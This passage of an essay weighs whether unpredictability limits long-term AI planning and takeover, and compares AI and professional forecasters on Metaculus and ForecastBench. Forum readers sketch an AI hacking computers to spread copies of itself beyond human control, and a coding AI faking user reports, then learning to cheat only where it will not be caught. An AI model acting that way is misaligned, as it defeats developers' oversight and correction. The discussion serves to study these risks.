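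Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the forum discussion that arguments from chaos apply to systems that stay within bounds, whereas wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time. Barak answered that a simple rule usually captures the predictable part of such growth, and that complicated strategies are more sensitive to noise. Kosoy replied that some processes move much more slowly than others, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what it should do now.

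A short-term advantage can also grow into a long-term one without any long-range forecasting. An investor who earns 7% a year multiplies the original money about 29 times in 50 years, while one who earns 5% multiplies it about 11 times. The first investor only had to choose slightly better each year. People with AI helpers can compound their gains too, so the outcome depends on whether they can match the other side's yearly return.

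The world also allows far more moves than any board game, so a planner has more chances to find a short plan that works. If each step has a 90% chance of working, a three-step plan succeeds 73% of the time. A reader of Barak's blog pointed out that an AI needs only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. A forum reader suggested that a superintelligent AI would skip elaborate strategies and use its engineering skill to break into computers and spread copies of itself, after which people could no longer stop it.

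Barak answered that both sides would have AI tools for finding security flaws, so attackers wouldn't necessarily gain an advantage. AIs later broke into the simulated network Zero Energy, but this doesn't refute him, because the network had no security team. However, the argument is now about whether attack or defence is easier rather than about long-range planning, and unpredictability does little to settle that.

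An adversary may also gather resources before the contest starts. People would then lose the kind of head start that let an amateur beat Stockfish when it played without its queen. Barak thought people would keep AI systems out of powerful positions unless the systems were far better than human leaders. Kosoy replied that an AI might be that much better, might pose as a person, or might work through people who gain money and status by helping it.

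### Whether the helpers stay short-term

People can use short-term AIs to check a long-term one only if the short-term ones do what people want. Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, partly because rewards for distant results are hard to learn from. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a system reaches a reward 50 steps away in about one attempt in 200. Unlike a chess program, a system acting in the world often can't return to an earlier position and try again.

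They also argue that training on a short-term objective doesn't normally produce a long-term goal. A language model trained to predict the next word could improve its total score by writing "blah" over and over. The first few would score badly, but after about ten repetitions the next "blah" would be easy to predict. OpenAI's GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction of human-written text separately.

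One reader described how a long-term goal might arise anyway. Suppose developers reward a programming AI according to what users report in the first hour. The AI may learn to fake the reports. If the developers discover this weeks later and penalise it, the AI may learn to stop cheating, or to cheat only in ways that nobody will discover later. In the second case the AI has to look further ahead, so the developers have accidentally given it a longer-term goal. The reader roughly guessed that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using the methods of the time.

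Edelman doubted that an AI could hide its tampering so well, and expected businesses to act once it cost them money. Edelman also noted that the essay's main claim would fail only if short-term AIs developed long-term goals almost every time, since otherwise people could use the ones that hadn't. This reply is reasonable if people can tell which AIs have developed such goals. Another reader thought almost everyone might adopt a long-term AI even if its advantage were small, equivalent to 50% more compute. Barak replied that training costs might rise so quickly with the length of the plan that the most economical systems would plan over much shorter periods than a takeover would need.

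### Forecasting contests

If unpredictability limits intelligent planners, it should also limit forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Typical questions in Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. The table shows the professionals' lead in each comparison, as reported in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

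| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least this large about 93.5% of the time. That figure implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about six points in the bots' favor to a similar lead for the professionals.

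The tie could mean that both teams have learned nearly everything that anyone could know about these questions in advance. It could equally mean that the bots are passing the professionals on their way to much better forecasts. A common way of scoring forecasts, the squared error, shows why one result can't separate the two. If an event has probability p given everything a forecaster could know, and the forecaster says q, then

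expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Skill cannot remove the first term. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster still has an expected error of 0.21, and one who says 60% has 0.22. Two forecasters who both say 70% will tie, but so will two who both say 60% and could still improve.

The first term can also shrink if a forecaster finds new information. Suppose research could divide these 70% questions into two equal groups, with probabilities of 95% and 45%. The smallest possible error would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.15. The limit on accuracy for forecasters who read the news may therefore not apply to a system that can examine far more evidence.

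The timing of the gains doesn't settle the matter either. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but only one point from spring to summer. The margin of error on that last change is about seven points either way, so it is consistent with either a plateau or continued gains at the earlier pace of nearly two points a month. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot, which suggests even the best single bots had room to improve.

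Results on ForecastBench, another comparison of people and AI, are equally ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported in July that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. The superforecasters last took the test in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance. It treats their level as a human reference point that AI may exceed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that accuracy means little without knowing how hard the questions were, so people can only rank forecasters against one another. Such a ranking doesn't show how far the winner is from the best possible forecast.

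*The Copier Line* (2026) compares ForecastBench's forecasters with prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. We would expect this result if forecasting accuracy were near a ceiling. But a market price combines what many people know, so it may be very hard to beat even if accuracy could still improve a lot.

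In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (August 2026) judged that language models were close to competing with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support the change of view.

Barak and Edelman expect AI to do well over short periods and lose its advantage over long ones. These contests test that claim only indirectly because, as Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out, all of Metaculus's questions in these comparisons are short-term. A more direct test would ask the same forecasters about events a month, a year and five years away, and measure how much newer models improve on a simple baseline at each distance. If Barak and Edelman are right, the improvement should shrink as the distance grows, but the five-year results would arrive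 long after developers had replaced the models that made the forecasts.
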